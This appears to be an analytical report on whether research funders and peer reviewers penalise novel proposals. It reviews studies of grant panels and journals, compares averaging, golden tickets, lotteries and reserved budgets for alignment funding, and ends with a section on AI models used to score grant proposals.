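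Reviewers can recognise a new idea that has ordinary keywords and references, but their ratings are flawed measures of novelty in other ways. According to *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), papers that cite more recent work get higher ratings for empirical novelty, though not for technical novelty. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) warns that reviewers may struggle to see what is new in a paper whose authors undersell it. A reviewer who dislikes an unfamiliar idea may also rate it as less original, which would hide a bias against novel work from a study that relies on those ratings.

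### An experiment at a medical school

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. The university's president emailed an open call for ideas about endocrine (hormone) disease, and individual researchers submitted 150 short proposals. The best 12 won $2,500 each, and the school used them to design a second round worth $1 million.

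The researchers recruited 142 accomplished faculty members as evaluators. About a third had published on the disease, a third had only coauthored papers with someone who had, and the rest had no connection to it. Each evaluator rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it, so they could not copy each other and gained nothing by agreeing.

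Evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own work. Boudreau and colleagues compared the keywords of each evaluator's publications with those of each proposal, and found that the closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower than the most distant. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, this is good evidence that closeness itself lowers scores. The researchers think specialists notice more flaws, rather than mark down rivals, because scores fell steadily with closeness and did not drop suddenly for direct competitors.

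A proposal's rank can therefore depend heavily on who reads it. When the researchers ranked the 150 proposals using only the score from each one's closest evaluator, a typical proposal moved 32 places from the full ranking, compared with about 50 if the proposals had been shuffled at random.

Novelty can't be assigned to proposals at random, so for this part of the study the researchers compared different proposals, adjusting for topic, length, number of figures and references, and the author's publication record. After these adjustments, the most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points or so lower than the least novel. Scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals, so the evaluators seem to have preferred moderate originality.

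*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's rank by an average of about seven places out of 150. Doubts about whether the research was feasible could explain less than half of that drop.

The evidence on novelty is much weaker than the evidence on closeness. Boudreau and colleagues had the author information they needed for only 689 pairs, or about 49 proposals at 14 scores each, which is few for a comparison with so many adjustments. Without adjustments, the gap shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.25, which could easily be chance. They report that adding more controls generally made the penalty larger, so the adjustments may be revealing a real effect. They also acknowledge that very novel proposals may be worse on average. If so, the low scores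 were accurate, though a funder seeking rare big successes might still want to fund some of these proposals.

Evaluators disagreed no more about the most novel proposals than about the others, though people often assume that unusual ideas split opinion. A funder who looked for novelty by picking divisive proposals would have missed many novel ones, because most evaluators gave them middling or low scores.

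Policy advice has relied on a simpler version of the result. The 2012 paper reported that evaluators "uniformly and systematically" gave lower scores as novelty increased. A policy brief from the Research Council of Norway repeats this finding and recommends diverse panels, lighter workloads and warnings to panel members about the bias. These measures are reasonable, but the 2016 paper suggests that only the most unusual proposals need them.

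### What public funders' records show

Swiss researchers who had done novel work were more likely to apply for a large grant and less likely to get it. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, studied all 255 applications made between 2008 and 2012 to SINERGIA, a Swiss National Science Foundation programme for teams attempting breakthrough research. They counted a scientist as novel if, in the previous three years, the scientist had published a paper that cited two journals no earlier paper had cited together, and at least 20 later papers reused the pairing.

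The reuse requirement excludes new combinations that later papers didn't use. The selection committee couldn't have applied it, because most of the later papers didn't exist yet. So if the committee penalised these applicants, it penalised people whose new combinations other scientists went on to use.

About 35 of the 255 applications had a novel scientist as leader. Roughly 29% of those won a grant, compared with 47% of the rest. After adjusting for factors including the team's publications, other funding and discipline, Ayoubi and colleagues estimate that a novel leader lowered the score by 0.7 points on a six-point scale and the chance of a grant by 31 percentage points. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few novel leaders, and the true reduction in score could be from almost nothing to 1.4 points.

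A few novel scientists on a team did no harm. Teams in which they made up a third or less did about as well as teams with none, while teams in which they made up more than two-thirds did clearly worse. The unadjusted figures also show that teams with many novel scientists were common at both ends of the scale:

| Score | Applications | Funded | Average share of novel scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
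| 6 (best) | 22 | 22 | 22% |
| 5 | 58 | 58 | 13% |
| 4 | 43 | 34 | 12% |
| 3 | 38 | 0 | 11% |
| 2 | 56 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 38 | 0 | 24% |

Only 22 applications got the top score, so this may be due to chance. But it fits the idea that the committee rejected much novel work while rating some of it very highly.

The European Research Council (ERC) is a useful test because the European Union set it up in 2007 specifically to fund high-risk, high-gain research. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan analysed about 8,700 applications from its first seven years in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022). They counted applicants as highly novel if at least one of their papers from the previous five years ranked in the top 1% of their field for novelty.

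Applicants with a highly novel paper won grants about as often as others overall. But they were also more likely to have written a very highly cited paper, and applicants with such papers had twice the average success rate. When Veugelers and colleagues compared applicants with similar records, those with a highly novel paper were less likely to win a grant. For someone with a 10% chance, the estimate implies a fall to about 7%. Even among applicants with a very highly cited paper, those who had also done highly novel work did worse than those who hadn't.

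The penalty for novelty looked somewhat larger for early-career researchers, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), also finds a larger penalty for applicants outside top institutions. If panels do give well-known researchers more freedom to propose unusual work, unknown researchers with unusual agendas fare worst.

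Both the Swiss and European studies measure novelty in the applicant's past papers, not in the proposal. A researcher with a novel record could have proposed an ordinary project. The panels also knew who was applying, and ERC panels usually discuss proposals until they reach consensus. Some of the penalty may therefore come from the herding described in the previous section rather than from each member's own opinion.

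Veugelers and colleagues also review studies from other countries, most with similar results. In France, researchers with a history of novel work were more likely to apply to programmes for new areas but no more likely to get funding. Among more than 18,000 Australian proposals, those that combined more distant fields did worse. Removing the panel doesn't always produce riskier grants, though. An older programme at the US National Science Foundation let individual officers fund risky projects without sending them to reviewers, but the officers used only a small part of the money available.

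*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) examined funded and rejected applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and found no statistical association between a proposal's novelty and its chance of funding. The paper presents this as support for the view that funders favour conventional ideas, but the result supports that view only if the novel proposals were better to begin with. Otherwise, it shows that the funder is neutral between novel and conventional proposals.

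Overall, the most novel proposals probably face a modest penalty in public grant competitions. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the literature and attributes the penalty to reviewers' preoccupation with feasibility and their difficulty judging ideas far from what they know. However, the European and medical school results both became much clearer after statistical adjustment, so a reader who distrusts the adjustments could reasonably think the effect is smaller.

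### Whether reviewers' scores predict results

A penalty for novelty would matter less if reviewers could tell which projects will succeed. The largest test of whether they can is Li and Agha's 2015 study, which followed 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH panels give each application a percentile score, and the agency funds applications roughly in that order. The study appears with teaching notes as Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*

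Li and Agha found that, among applicants with similar publication records, experience and institutions, a grant score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1% of their year. The scores were therefore especially good at predicting the biggest successes, which is evidence against the claim that panels can recognise only safe work.

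Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about how well scores predict productivity. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20 percentiles, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded only the better-scored half, it would have selected 58% of the grants that turned out to be in the more cited half, compared with 50% under random selection.

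Both analyses can be right. A small average difference adds up over thousands of grants, but it is a poor guide to which of two good proposals will do better. An alignment funder choosing between two strong applications should probably not put much weight on a small difference in scores.

Neither analysis shows how NIH treats novel proposals, since both cover only funded grants. Li and Agha argue that if panels often rejected brilliant ideas, scores wouldn't predict hits so well among the grants they funded. That is some reassurance, but the funded grants may not include the strangest ideas. Citations are also a poor measure of novel work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers have more variable success and get their citations later, mostly from other fields. In a summary on the website Social Science Space, they add that moderately novel papers take at least nine years to show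 a clear advantage. A funder that checked its grants after five years could conclude that its conventional choices were better.

### The evidence from 49 journals

The best evidence that peer review doesn't disadvantage novel papers comes from Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*. They obtained journals' records of rejected as well as accepted papers, which researchers rarely get to see. The data cover 20,538 papers submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physical science journals. They measured novelty by the rarest pairs of journals in each paper's references, and conventionality by its typical pairs, so a paper could score high on both.

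Papers in the most novel fifth had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than papers in the least novel fifth, a substantial advantage given the average rate of 32%. The gap for conventionality was even larger, at 19.9 points. The papers that did best generally had a few unusual combinations within an otherwise familiar literature. This fits the Swiss finding that a few novel scientists did not harm a team, and it suggests that a researcher with a strange idea should connect it to work that reviewers already know.

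The advantage for novel papers came more from editors than from reviewers. Reviewers across the journals favoured novel and conventional papers about equally, and didn't disagree more about the novel ones. But when two papers had equally favourable reviews, editors were 7 percentage points more likely to accept one from the most novel fifth than one from the least novel fifth. At *Cell* the gap was 18 points. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that *Cell* may be unusual in having evaluators with enough time and expertise to understand complicated new ideas.

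The study calculated novelty from the published version of each paper, so it excluded rejected papers that the researchers couldn't find in print elsewhere. About half of *Cell*'s rejected papers are missing for this reason. If very novel papers were less likely to find any publisher, their rejections would be missing most often, and the study would underestimate their risk of rejection. The researchers also checked a smaller set of papers as originally submitted to *Cell* and got similar results, which makes a large error less likely.

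Other evidence suggests that novel papers face difficulties that acceptance rates don't show, including delays and publication in less prominent journals. Liang, Mao and Li studied about 700,000 publications and found that journals took longer to handle more novel papers, according to Information Matters' *higher novelty longer handling process evidence from 700 thousand of publications* (2022). Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel papers appear in journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) 18% lower than for similar conventional papers.

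The findings on journals and funders may not contradict each other. Gross and Bergstrom's model, described earlier, predicts that fair-minded reviewers will resist a surprising proposal but welcome the same idea once results support it. In the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), a press release about the journal study, Teplitskiy likewise cautions that novel ideas may still face a disadvantage at earlier stages. Novel proposals may also be weaker on average than novel papers, because many bad ideas fail before anyone writes them up as papers.

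### Applicants who expect cautious reviewers

Researchers may give up on novel ideas before any evaluator sees them. Suppose a researcher has time for one application and believes a safe project has a 25% chance of funding and a bold one 10%. She will submit the bold project only if she thinks it is at least two and a half times as valuable, so the panel will never see a bold project she considers twice as valuable.

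The statistics are hard to interpret because applicants choose which ideas to submit. If only exceptionally promising bold projects reach the panel, they may win funding as often as safe ones even though the panel holds them to a higher standard. The Novo Nordisk result could come from a neutral foundation, or from a biased one whose applicants had already dropped their weaker bold ideas. Journal statistics have the same problem, since authors choose what to write up and where to send it.

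The ERC study has the most direct evidence that rejection changes what researchers do. Early-career applicants who reached the second stage and then failed published fewer highly novel papers over the next five years, while grant winners published about as many as before. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously call this a "lesson learned", meaning that rejected applicants may have concluded that novelty isn't rewarded. A lack of money could also explain the drop, since researchers without a large grant may be unable to afford risky projects, whatever they think reviewers want.

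Fear of reviewers doesn't seem to stop novel researchers from applying. In Switzerland, novel scientists were about 15% more likely to apply to SINERGIA than comparable scientists who weren't novel. ERC applicants had published highly novel papers at almost exactly the worldwide rate. But these figures don't measure how novel the proposals were. An original researcher could still propose a conventional project, as some of the Dutch grant applicants mentioned earlier did because they expected the panel to be cautious.

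Rejection can also end a line of research. Boudreau and colleagues cite a 1990 survey by Chubin and Hackett in which between a third and a half of scientists whose proposals failed stopped working on the idea. Some of those ideas probably deserved to be dropped. In a field with several independent funders, a rejected researcher can apply to another.

If researchers hear that panels punish all novelty, they may withhold moderately original proposals that reviewers would have liked. A funder could correct this impression with little effort by publishing some of the unusual proposals it has funded, along with the success rate for proposals its staff considered unusual.

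### What carries over to alignment funding

Almost none of the evaluators in these studies were formally rewarded for agreeing with each other, so adding such a reward would probably increase any existing penalty for novelty. Evaluators would have a reason to lower their scores for proposals they expect colleagues to dislike, but not for mildly original ones that everyone likes. The reward would therefore do the most harm to the highly novel proposals that evaluators already tend to mark down.

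Alignment funders mostly judge research before it is done, so the grant studies are a better guide than the journal study. Still, *Cell*'s editors used their discretion after reading the reviews to accept more novel work, which is encouraging for a funder like Coefficient Giving. But the American programme officers left most of their budget for risky projects unspent. Discretion seems to help only if the people who have it want to take risks and have time to understand what they are funding. Alignment funders have few staff for the sums they give away, so they may not have that time.

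A funder's stated preference for risky research isn't enough either. The ERC told its panels that it wanted high-risk research and still seems to have penalised applicants with novel records. Many alignment funders call their approach hits-based, which should help if it changes how they judge their staff, but unusual applicants can't be sure that it does.

The field's small size could push scores in either direction. A proposal in mechanistic interpretability will often go to someone who works on it, and the medical school experiment suggests that person will score it harshly. A strange new agenda has no specialists, so its evaluators will all be relatively distant and might be more generous. If the two effects were similar in size, they could roughly cancel out. But even the most distant evaluators in the experiment were medical researchers at the same university. An expert on neural networks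 reading a proposal in pure mathematics or philosophy may be much further from the subject, and may not understand the proposal.

Personal acquaintance probably works against outsiders. The medical school hid every author's name, but alignment evaluators often know the applicants or can guess who they are from the idea. Boudreau and colleagues describe another study by Li, in which NIH committees knew who the applicants were. Proposals that cited committee members were more likely to win, and the committees also judged those proposals more accurately. Alignment evaluators may likewise favour people whose work they know, partly for good reasons. A newcomer with an unfamiliar agenda would then be at a disadvantage and would also be judged less accurately.

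The usual measures of novelty would work badly in a field as young as alignment. Many alignment ideas first appear in forum posts that cite few journals, and nobody has tagged the literature with standard keywords. An agenda's novelty also fades quickly. AI control, for example, went from a new idea to an established agenda within a few years. Researchers would probably have to compare the texts of proposals, or ask several people with different views of the alignment problem how unusual each proposal is.

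A funder such as grantmaking.ai could still run a version of the medical school experiment. Its first round drew nearly four times as many applications as the medical school's. The funder could assign applications to evaluators at random, record how close each evaluator's own work is to the proposal, and offer a randomly chosen half of the evaluators a bonus for matching their colleagues' scores. If that half scored the most unusual proposals lower than the other half did, the difference would measure the effect of the bonus.

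## How scores become grants: averages, champions and lotteries

The way a funder combines evaluators' scores can lead it to fund mostly conventional research, even if the evaluators score honestly and independently. Suppose three evaluators mark each proposal from 1 to 10, and a fund supports every proposal that averages at least 7. A proposal with scores of 7, 7 and 7 gets a grant. One with scores of 10, 9 and 1 averages 6.7 and gets nothing, although two of the three evaluators clearly preferred it.

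Under this rule, a single low score can block a proposal. If one evaluator gives it 1, it can reach the bar only if both of the others give it 10. One person's objection would matter less on a bigger panel. With ten evaluators, the other nine would need to average only about 7.7. But if a third of the field dislikes an agenda this much, its proposals will average about 6.7 however many evaluators the fund asks.

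### When averaging is a mistake

The fund is right to reject the divisive proposal if the evaluator who gave it 1 has noticed that it depends on a false theorem. Averaging also works well if all three evaluators are trying to measure the same quality and make random errors of similar size. The wide spread is then due to chance, and 6.7 is a reasonable estimate. Averaging works in this case even if a few projects produce most of a field's value, because a proposal with a higher average is still more likely to be one of them.

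Alignment evaluators may also disagree because they hold rival views of the problem and nobody knows whose view is correct. Suppose each of the three is equally likely to be right, and each extra point on the scale doubles a proposal's value. If a proposal that deserves a 7 is worth $1 million, a 10 is worth $8 million, a 9 is worth $4 million and a 1 is worth about $16,000. The divisive proposal is then worth about $4 million on average, four times as much as the one that got the grant. If each extra point added the same amount of value instead, the proposal with three 7s would be slightly better.

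The fund needs to know what its scores mean before it averages them. It could ask evaluators to estimate a project's value directly and average those estimates. But one evaluator could then dominate the average by naming an enormous figure, so the fund would have to limit each person's influence.

### What scientists would do with the same scores

NIH, the US medical research funder, ranks applications by their average score and departs from that order only about 5% of the time. In *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader tested whether scientists who win NIH grants would use the same rule. They invited 6,678 of these scientists, and 563 completed one of two experiments.

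In the first experiment, 313 scientists each ranked four sets of four projects by how much they wanted to fund them. The projects had titles and summaries from real NIH grants, but the researchers made up scores from thirty reviewers for each one. The average score mattered most. Raising it by one standard deviation made a scientist 18 percentage points more likely to choose a project, from a baseline of 33%. When two projects had the same average, scientists slightly preferred the one that reviewers disagreed about. Raising the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread, by one standard deviation added 1.8 percentage points.

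Carson and colleagues calculate that scientists would accept an average 0.1 points lower for one more unit of variance. The proposal with scores of 10, 9 and 1 has a variance of about 16, so at that rate it would gain 1.6 points and easily beat the one with three 7s. That probably stretches the result too far, because the scientists showed no preference for projects whose scores fell into two separate clusters, though that estimate was imprecise. The study therefore supports giving some credit for ordinary disagreement more clearly than funding any proposal that splits a panel in two.

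Scientists whose own grants covered a similar subject gave more weight to disagreement among reviewers, and those furthest from the subject gave it almost none. The medical school experiment described earlier found that evaluators close to a subject give harsher scores. This result is encouraging because those specialists may still be willing to back a proposal that other reviewers disagree about.

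The second experiment tested the effect of a tighter budget by having another 250 scientists choose four projects out of ten and then drop one. They tended to drop a project with more disagreement than the three they kept. When they could add a fifth project instead, disagreement made no clear difference to their choice. Cutting a budget may therefore hurt divisive projects more than expanding it helps them.

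Carson and colleagues then applied the scientists' preferences to four sets of scores, including those from the two competitions that Lane's team studied. This changed about 5% of funding decisions, or 10% when they used the preferences of scientists closer to the subject. A funder could get part of this effect by using disagreement only to break ties, which are common when only a few people score each proposal.

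The experiments show what scientists would choose, but not which choices lead to better research. Carson and colleagues couldn't check whether projects that divided reviewers later did better, because NIH does not give researchers individual reviewers' scores.

### One keen recommender or the average of all

Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, the evaluator who gave the divisive proposal a 10 could fund it from the share of money she controls. Her colleague's 1 would make no difference unless he changed her mind.

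This method can leave out projects that everyone likes. Suppose three recommenders control $200,000 each, and every project needs $100,000. Each recommender rates two favourite projects 9, and both colleagues rate those projects 1. All three rate a seventh project 8. The six favourites average only 3.7 each but use up all the money, so the seventh project gets nothing.

The fund's Synthetic Mean Recommender would help the seventh project. It is a simulated extra recommender whose curves average all the real recommenders' curves, weighted to give each person equal influence. The software generates grant recommendations from these curves, as it does for a human recommender. In the example, a simulated recommender with $100,000 would give all of it to the seventh project.

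The simulated recommender's role has grown. The fund's account of its late-2023 round, Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), describes only human recommenders. The simulated recommender accounted for $1.69 million in 2024, or 9% of the total, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. It accounted for $3.58 million (10%) in 2025 and, on Manifund's figures, $10.40 million (16%) in 2026.

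The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 announcement shows how much of each grant came from the simulated recommender and how much from the three groups of human recommenders, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks.

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
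| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $0 | $147,000 |
| Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |

The Synthetic Mean Recommender contributed nothing to 57 of the 88 grants, and 30 came entirely from one human track. Three fairly established organisations, FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, received 42% of the simulated recommender's money. But the simulated recommender also funded several small theoretical alignment projects, including the Eisenstat Research Program. Averaging estimates of value can help unusual work, because one very keen recommender can raise the average a lot.

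A zero in the last column doesn't prove that the recommenders had a low average opinion of a project, because the human tracks may have already given it so much that another dollar looked less useful. The fund could learn more by running its software on the same curves with and without the simulated recommender, and it could publish which projects gained or lost.

### Golden tickets

A funder that relies on averages can still give each evaluator a golden ticket, or wildcard, to fund one proposal per round whatever the rest of the panel thinks. The Villum Foundation in Denmark uses golden tickets in a programme for untested ideas. The foundation explains in *Villum Experiment 2025* that panels which decide by consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas that seem "unripe, too risky and even naive at first glance".

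Under the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three members of a 21-person panel independently rate each anonymous application. Every panel member also has one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. At the end, the foundation can disqualify applicants after screening their CVs.

Feliciani (2026) points out in *Wildcard in the review panel* that the timing matters. Evaluators who use their tickets before seeing other people's scores may waste them on proposals that would have won anyway. If they wait until after the panel discussion, they may be deterred by learning that everyone else dislikes the idea. A funder could avoid both problems by having each evaluator submit a short, sealed, ranked list of proposals before the meeting. Each ticket would then go to the first proposal on that evaluator's list that the panel turned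 down.

There is little evidence yet on whether golden tickets lead to better research. Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, an interview study, found that the Villum programme generally succeeds in promoting risky, novel research. However, the Villum Foundation paid for the wider study. The programme also hides applicants' names, so the interviews can't show how much the tickets contributed. Feliciani notes that a funder would need many years to measure the tickets' effect, since so few proposals win only because of one. Some evaluators may also leave their tickets unused because backing a proposal alone could hurt their reputation.

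A trial giving ten evaluators a $50,000 ticket each would cost an alignment funder $500,000, less than 1% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The main risk is that evaluators would use the tickets to fund friends or personal hobbies. Feliciani suggests requiring evaluators to explain why their chosen proposal deserves money and why they expect the panel to reject it.

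### Lotteries above a quality bar

A funder can also choose some grants by lottery, usually from the proposals that evaluators have judged good enough. If 30 proposals qualify and the fund can afford ten, each has a one in three chance. Funding by rank would instead guarantee grants to the top ten and reject the other 20.

The fund loses little if evaluators can't reliably rank the proposals above the bar. *Silicon Reviewers* reports that a quarter of funding decisions would reverse with different reviewers. Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review*, which compares a panel with applicants reviewing one another, calls selection for funding "fundamentally unstable". NIH's scores also do little to predict which of two good applications will be more productive, as the previous section described.

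The Austrian Science Fund has used a lottery since 2019 in its 1000 Ideas programme, which gives €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years of high-risk research. Its scientific board screens anonymous applications, an international jury decides which are fundable, and the fund chooses the winners partly at random. Technopolis, a consultancy, compared the programme with the fund's ordinary grants. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports that success depended less on applicants' past citations and more on signs of novelty and work across disciplines. The funded projects' citation counts also varied more. About a quarter of the winners said they had failed to achieve their original aims, though most had no trouble publishing.

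Vingre credits the lottery with changing which applicants succeed. However, a fair draw gives every proposal in it the same chance, so it can remove a penalty for novelty but can't create a preference for it. If novel applicants did better than others, the jury, the anonymity or the programme's stated aims must have helped. An alignment funder that copied only the lottery might get a smaller effect.

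A lottery also doesn't help proposals below the bar. With a bar of 7, the proposal that scored 10, 9 and 1 would not enter the draw. The fund could lower the bar to 6, or admit any proposal that at least one evaluator scored 9 or more.

The opposite problem is a threshold that excludes almost nobody. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that only about 5% of proposals now fall below a 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in previous years. They argue that AI-assisted writing has made it harder to judge a proposal's substance from its form, and that funders should consider lotteries. But if 95% of proposals pass the threshold, a lottery among them is almost the same as drawing from all applicants, so evaluators would first need a better test of quality.

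A German foundation tried holding the lottery before peer review, so that reviewers had fewer applications to read. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) reports that this can raise women's chance of success by almost a quarter and reduce costs. Alignment funders with few staff could use the saved time to read each remaining proposal more closely. But reviewers still choose the winners, so an early lottery won't remove any bias they may have against novel work.

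In *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019), the philosopher Shahar Avin simulated how random funding affects a whole field. The model represents possible research projects as places on a landscape, with the most important projects on the highest ground. Researchers with grants explore uphill from where they start, and a central funder chooses who gets the next grants. Under peer review, the funder picks the most promising projects in areas that researchers have already made visible. A lottery sends some researchers into unexplored areas. On large landscapes, funding with a random element did significantly better than peer review, but the advantage depended on the landscape's size.

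Avin's result is more relevant to alignment than to a mature science, because alignment is a young field and much of its landscape is probably unexplored. However, the simulation measures only how much the field discovers. It leaves out harmful projects and researchers who quit after losing a draw. Lotteries therefore seem best suited to small first grants, and unsuitable for deciding whether an organisation with thirty staff gets its next year's budget.

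### Money for neglected agendas

When money is reserved for an agenda, its proposals compete only with each other. The Corrigibility Research Fund reserves money for one subject, and the 1000 Ideas programme reserves it for high-risk research in general. Vingre argues that a separate programme makes it acceptable for projects to be unconventional or to fail, which is hard to reproduce inside an ordinary programme.

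If a fund reserves 10% of its budget for a neglected agenda, and the projects it supports with that money are half as valuable as those it would otherwise have funded, it loses 5% of its total value. That loss is modest if the main agendas might be mistaken, but it brings no benefit if the neglected agenda has no prospects. A fund could limit the loss by reserving money for a few years at a time and returning whatever it can't spend well.

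The reserved money also has to reach the intended projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the three recommenders on its Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million in 2025, but they directed $13.99 million. Applications that mentioned freedom as an aim received only $11.82 million from all the tracks together, so at least $2.17 million of the Freedom Track's money went to other projects. The fund says that recommenders crossed track boundaries substantially that year. In 2026 the Freedom Track directed $31.22 million, about half the round. Choosing recommenders for their interest in a subject gives them influence, but it doesn't reserve money for that subject.

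The fund also needs a way to decide which agendas are neglected. If the usual evaluators choose, they may pick agendas that are already becoming popular. A simple rule, such as reserving money for agendas that received under 1% of the previous year's funding, would reduce this risk. Researchers could still relabel ordinary work to qualify, so someone would need to check that proposals fit the agendas they claim.

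### Individual budgets and separate funders

A person with a grant budget can do more than an evaluator with a golden ticket, because they can support several projects and act before a panel meets. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, seven of the 88 recipients had already received more from speculators than the panel later recommended. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, got $235,000 from speculators, and the panel later recommended $85,000, all from the Main Track.

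Those seven recipients received $590,000 more than the panel recommended, out of about $7.7 million that speculators had awarded to projects on the list. This difference understates how often speculators and the panel disagreed, because the list excludes projects the panel rejected entirely. A principal who wants grantors to be independent of the panel could give them fixed budgets for several years instead of adjusting budgets after each round.

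Individual budgets can also help people who don't apply. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can recommend any organisation in the world, whether or not it has asked for money. But a newcomer still has to come to an evaluator's attention, and one person has less time than a panel to check a project and is more likely to fund people they already know.

Separate funders, like separate speculators, give an unusual proposal more chances, as long as they don't all follow the same advisers. But researchers then have to write more applications, and evaluators read the same proposals several times.

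A single funder can get some of this benefit by using two methods of selection. In a 2024 call for humanities and social science projects, the Volkswagen Foundation had a panel and the applicants themselves review the same proposals. It committed to funding the proposals that either group chose, according to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*. An alignment funder could similarly give two panels with different views of the problem half the money each, to spend without the other's approval.

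Funders with different tastes may still depend on the same source of wealth. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have a lot of money invested in AI, as do the OpenAI Foundation and donors who work at AI companies. A crash in AI companies' value could shrink several budgets at once. If funders behaved like the scientists in Carson's second experiment, they would cut divisive projects first.

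### Weak and harmful projects

All these methods will fund some projects that a panel would rightly have rejected. Suppose a fund receives 100 proposals costing $100,000 each. Five would succeed brilliantly and 95 would achieve nothing. Three evaluators read each proposal, and each of them independently loves a brilliant one 30% of the time and a worthless one 5% of the time. On average, the fund would get these results:

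| Rule | Brilliant projects funded | Worthless projects funded | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one evaluator loves it | 3.3 | 13.5 | $1.7 million |
| At least two evaluators love it | 1.1 | 0.7 | $0.2 million |

If a project needs only one enthusiast to be funded, most grants fail, but the fund finds three times as many brilliant projects. It spends about $1.5 million more and gets 2.2 more brilliant projects. The extra spending is justified if each additional brilliant project is worth more than about $680,000, or roughly seven times the cost of a grant. In a field where a few projects produce most of the value, they seem quite likely to be worth that much.

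The calculation changes if bad projects can do damage. In alignment, a project might help companies build dangerous systems sooner, or make an unsafe system look safe. If each worthless project had a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, a brilliant project would have to be worth about $1.3 million to justify the looser rule. If the possible harm were larger, requiring a second supporter could easily be the better choice. A lottery is as likely to pick a dangerous long shot as a harmless one, so evaluators have to exclude dangerous proposals before the draw.

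The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders publicly disown a recommendation, and at least one did so for two of the 88 grants in 2025. This warns other donors but doesn't stop the grant. In 2026 the organisation that runs the process also consulted nine outside groups about 30 to 35 disputed grants, though it says their opinions weren't binding. Manifund reports that the organisation's chief executive later acknowledged that the 2026 process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some recommended projects had not gone ahead.

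Before the round begins, a fund could prevent some of this trouble by asking evaluators to report possible harm separately from merit. An evaluator who gave the divisive proposal a score of 1 because she thought it would fail could not stop a colleague from funding it. If she thought it might speed up the development of dangerous AI, the fund would hold the grant until someone had investigated.

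## AI models as evaluators of research

An AI language model can assess a grant proposal in minutes for a few dollars, which gives funders with few staff a reason to try one. Developers usually test these models by comparing their scores with human reviewers' scores, and sometimes train them to reproduce those scores. Both practices favour models that predict other evaluators' judgements, much as rewarding people for agreement favours those who do the same. If several funders use the same model, they also share its mistakes.

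### How training pulls unusual proposals toward the average

If a developer trains a model to predict the scores reviewers gave past proposals, and training minimizes the squared error, the best prediction is the average score that similar proposals received. If half the reviewers gave proposals of some kind 9 out of 10 and the other half gave them 3, the model should predict 6, which makes a divisive proposal look mediocre. Predicting 6 gives a squared error of 9 every time, while predicting 9 would be exactly right half the time but give an average squared error of 18.

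The model also has little training data on unfamiliar proposals. Suppose the average score is 5 and the text of a proposal suggests a 9. If similar text has predicted reviewers' scores well, the model might move 60% of the way from 5 to 9 and predict 7.4. If the data contain little similar text, it might move only 10% of the way and predict 5.4. Predictions for bad unfamiliar proposals also move toward the average, so this isn't a bias against novelty overall. But a fund that supports only the top tenth of proposals by predicted score will reject nearly all the unfamiliar ones, good and bad.

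This applies less directly to general-purpose chatbots, which may not have been trained on grant scores. But a funder still has to choose a model and write its instructions. If it picks the combination that best matches its old panel's verdicts, it is again selecting for agreement.

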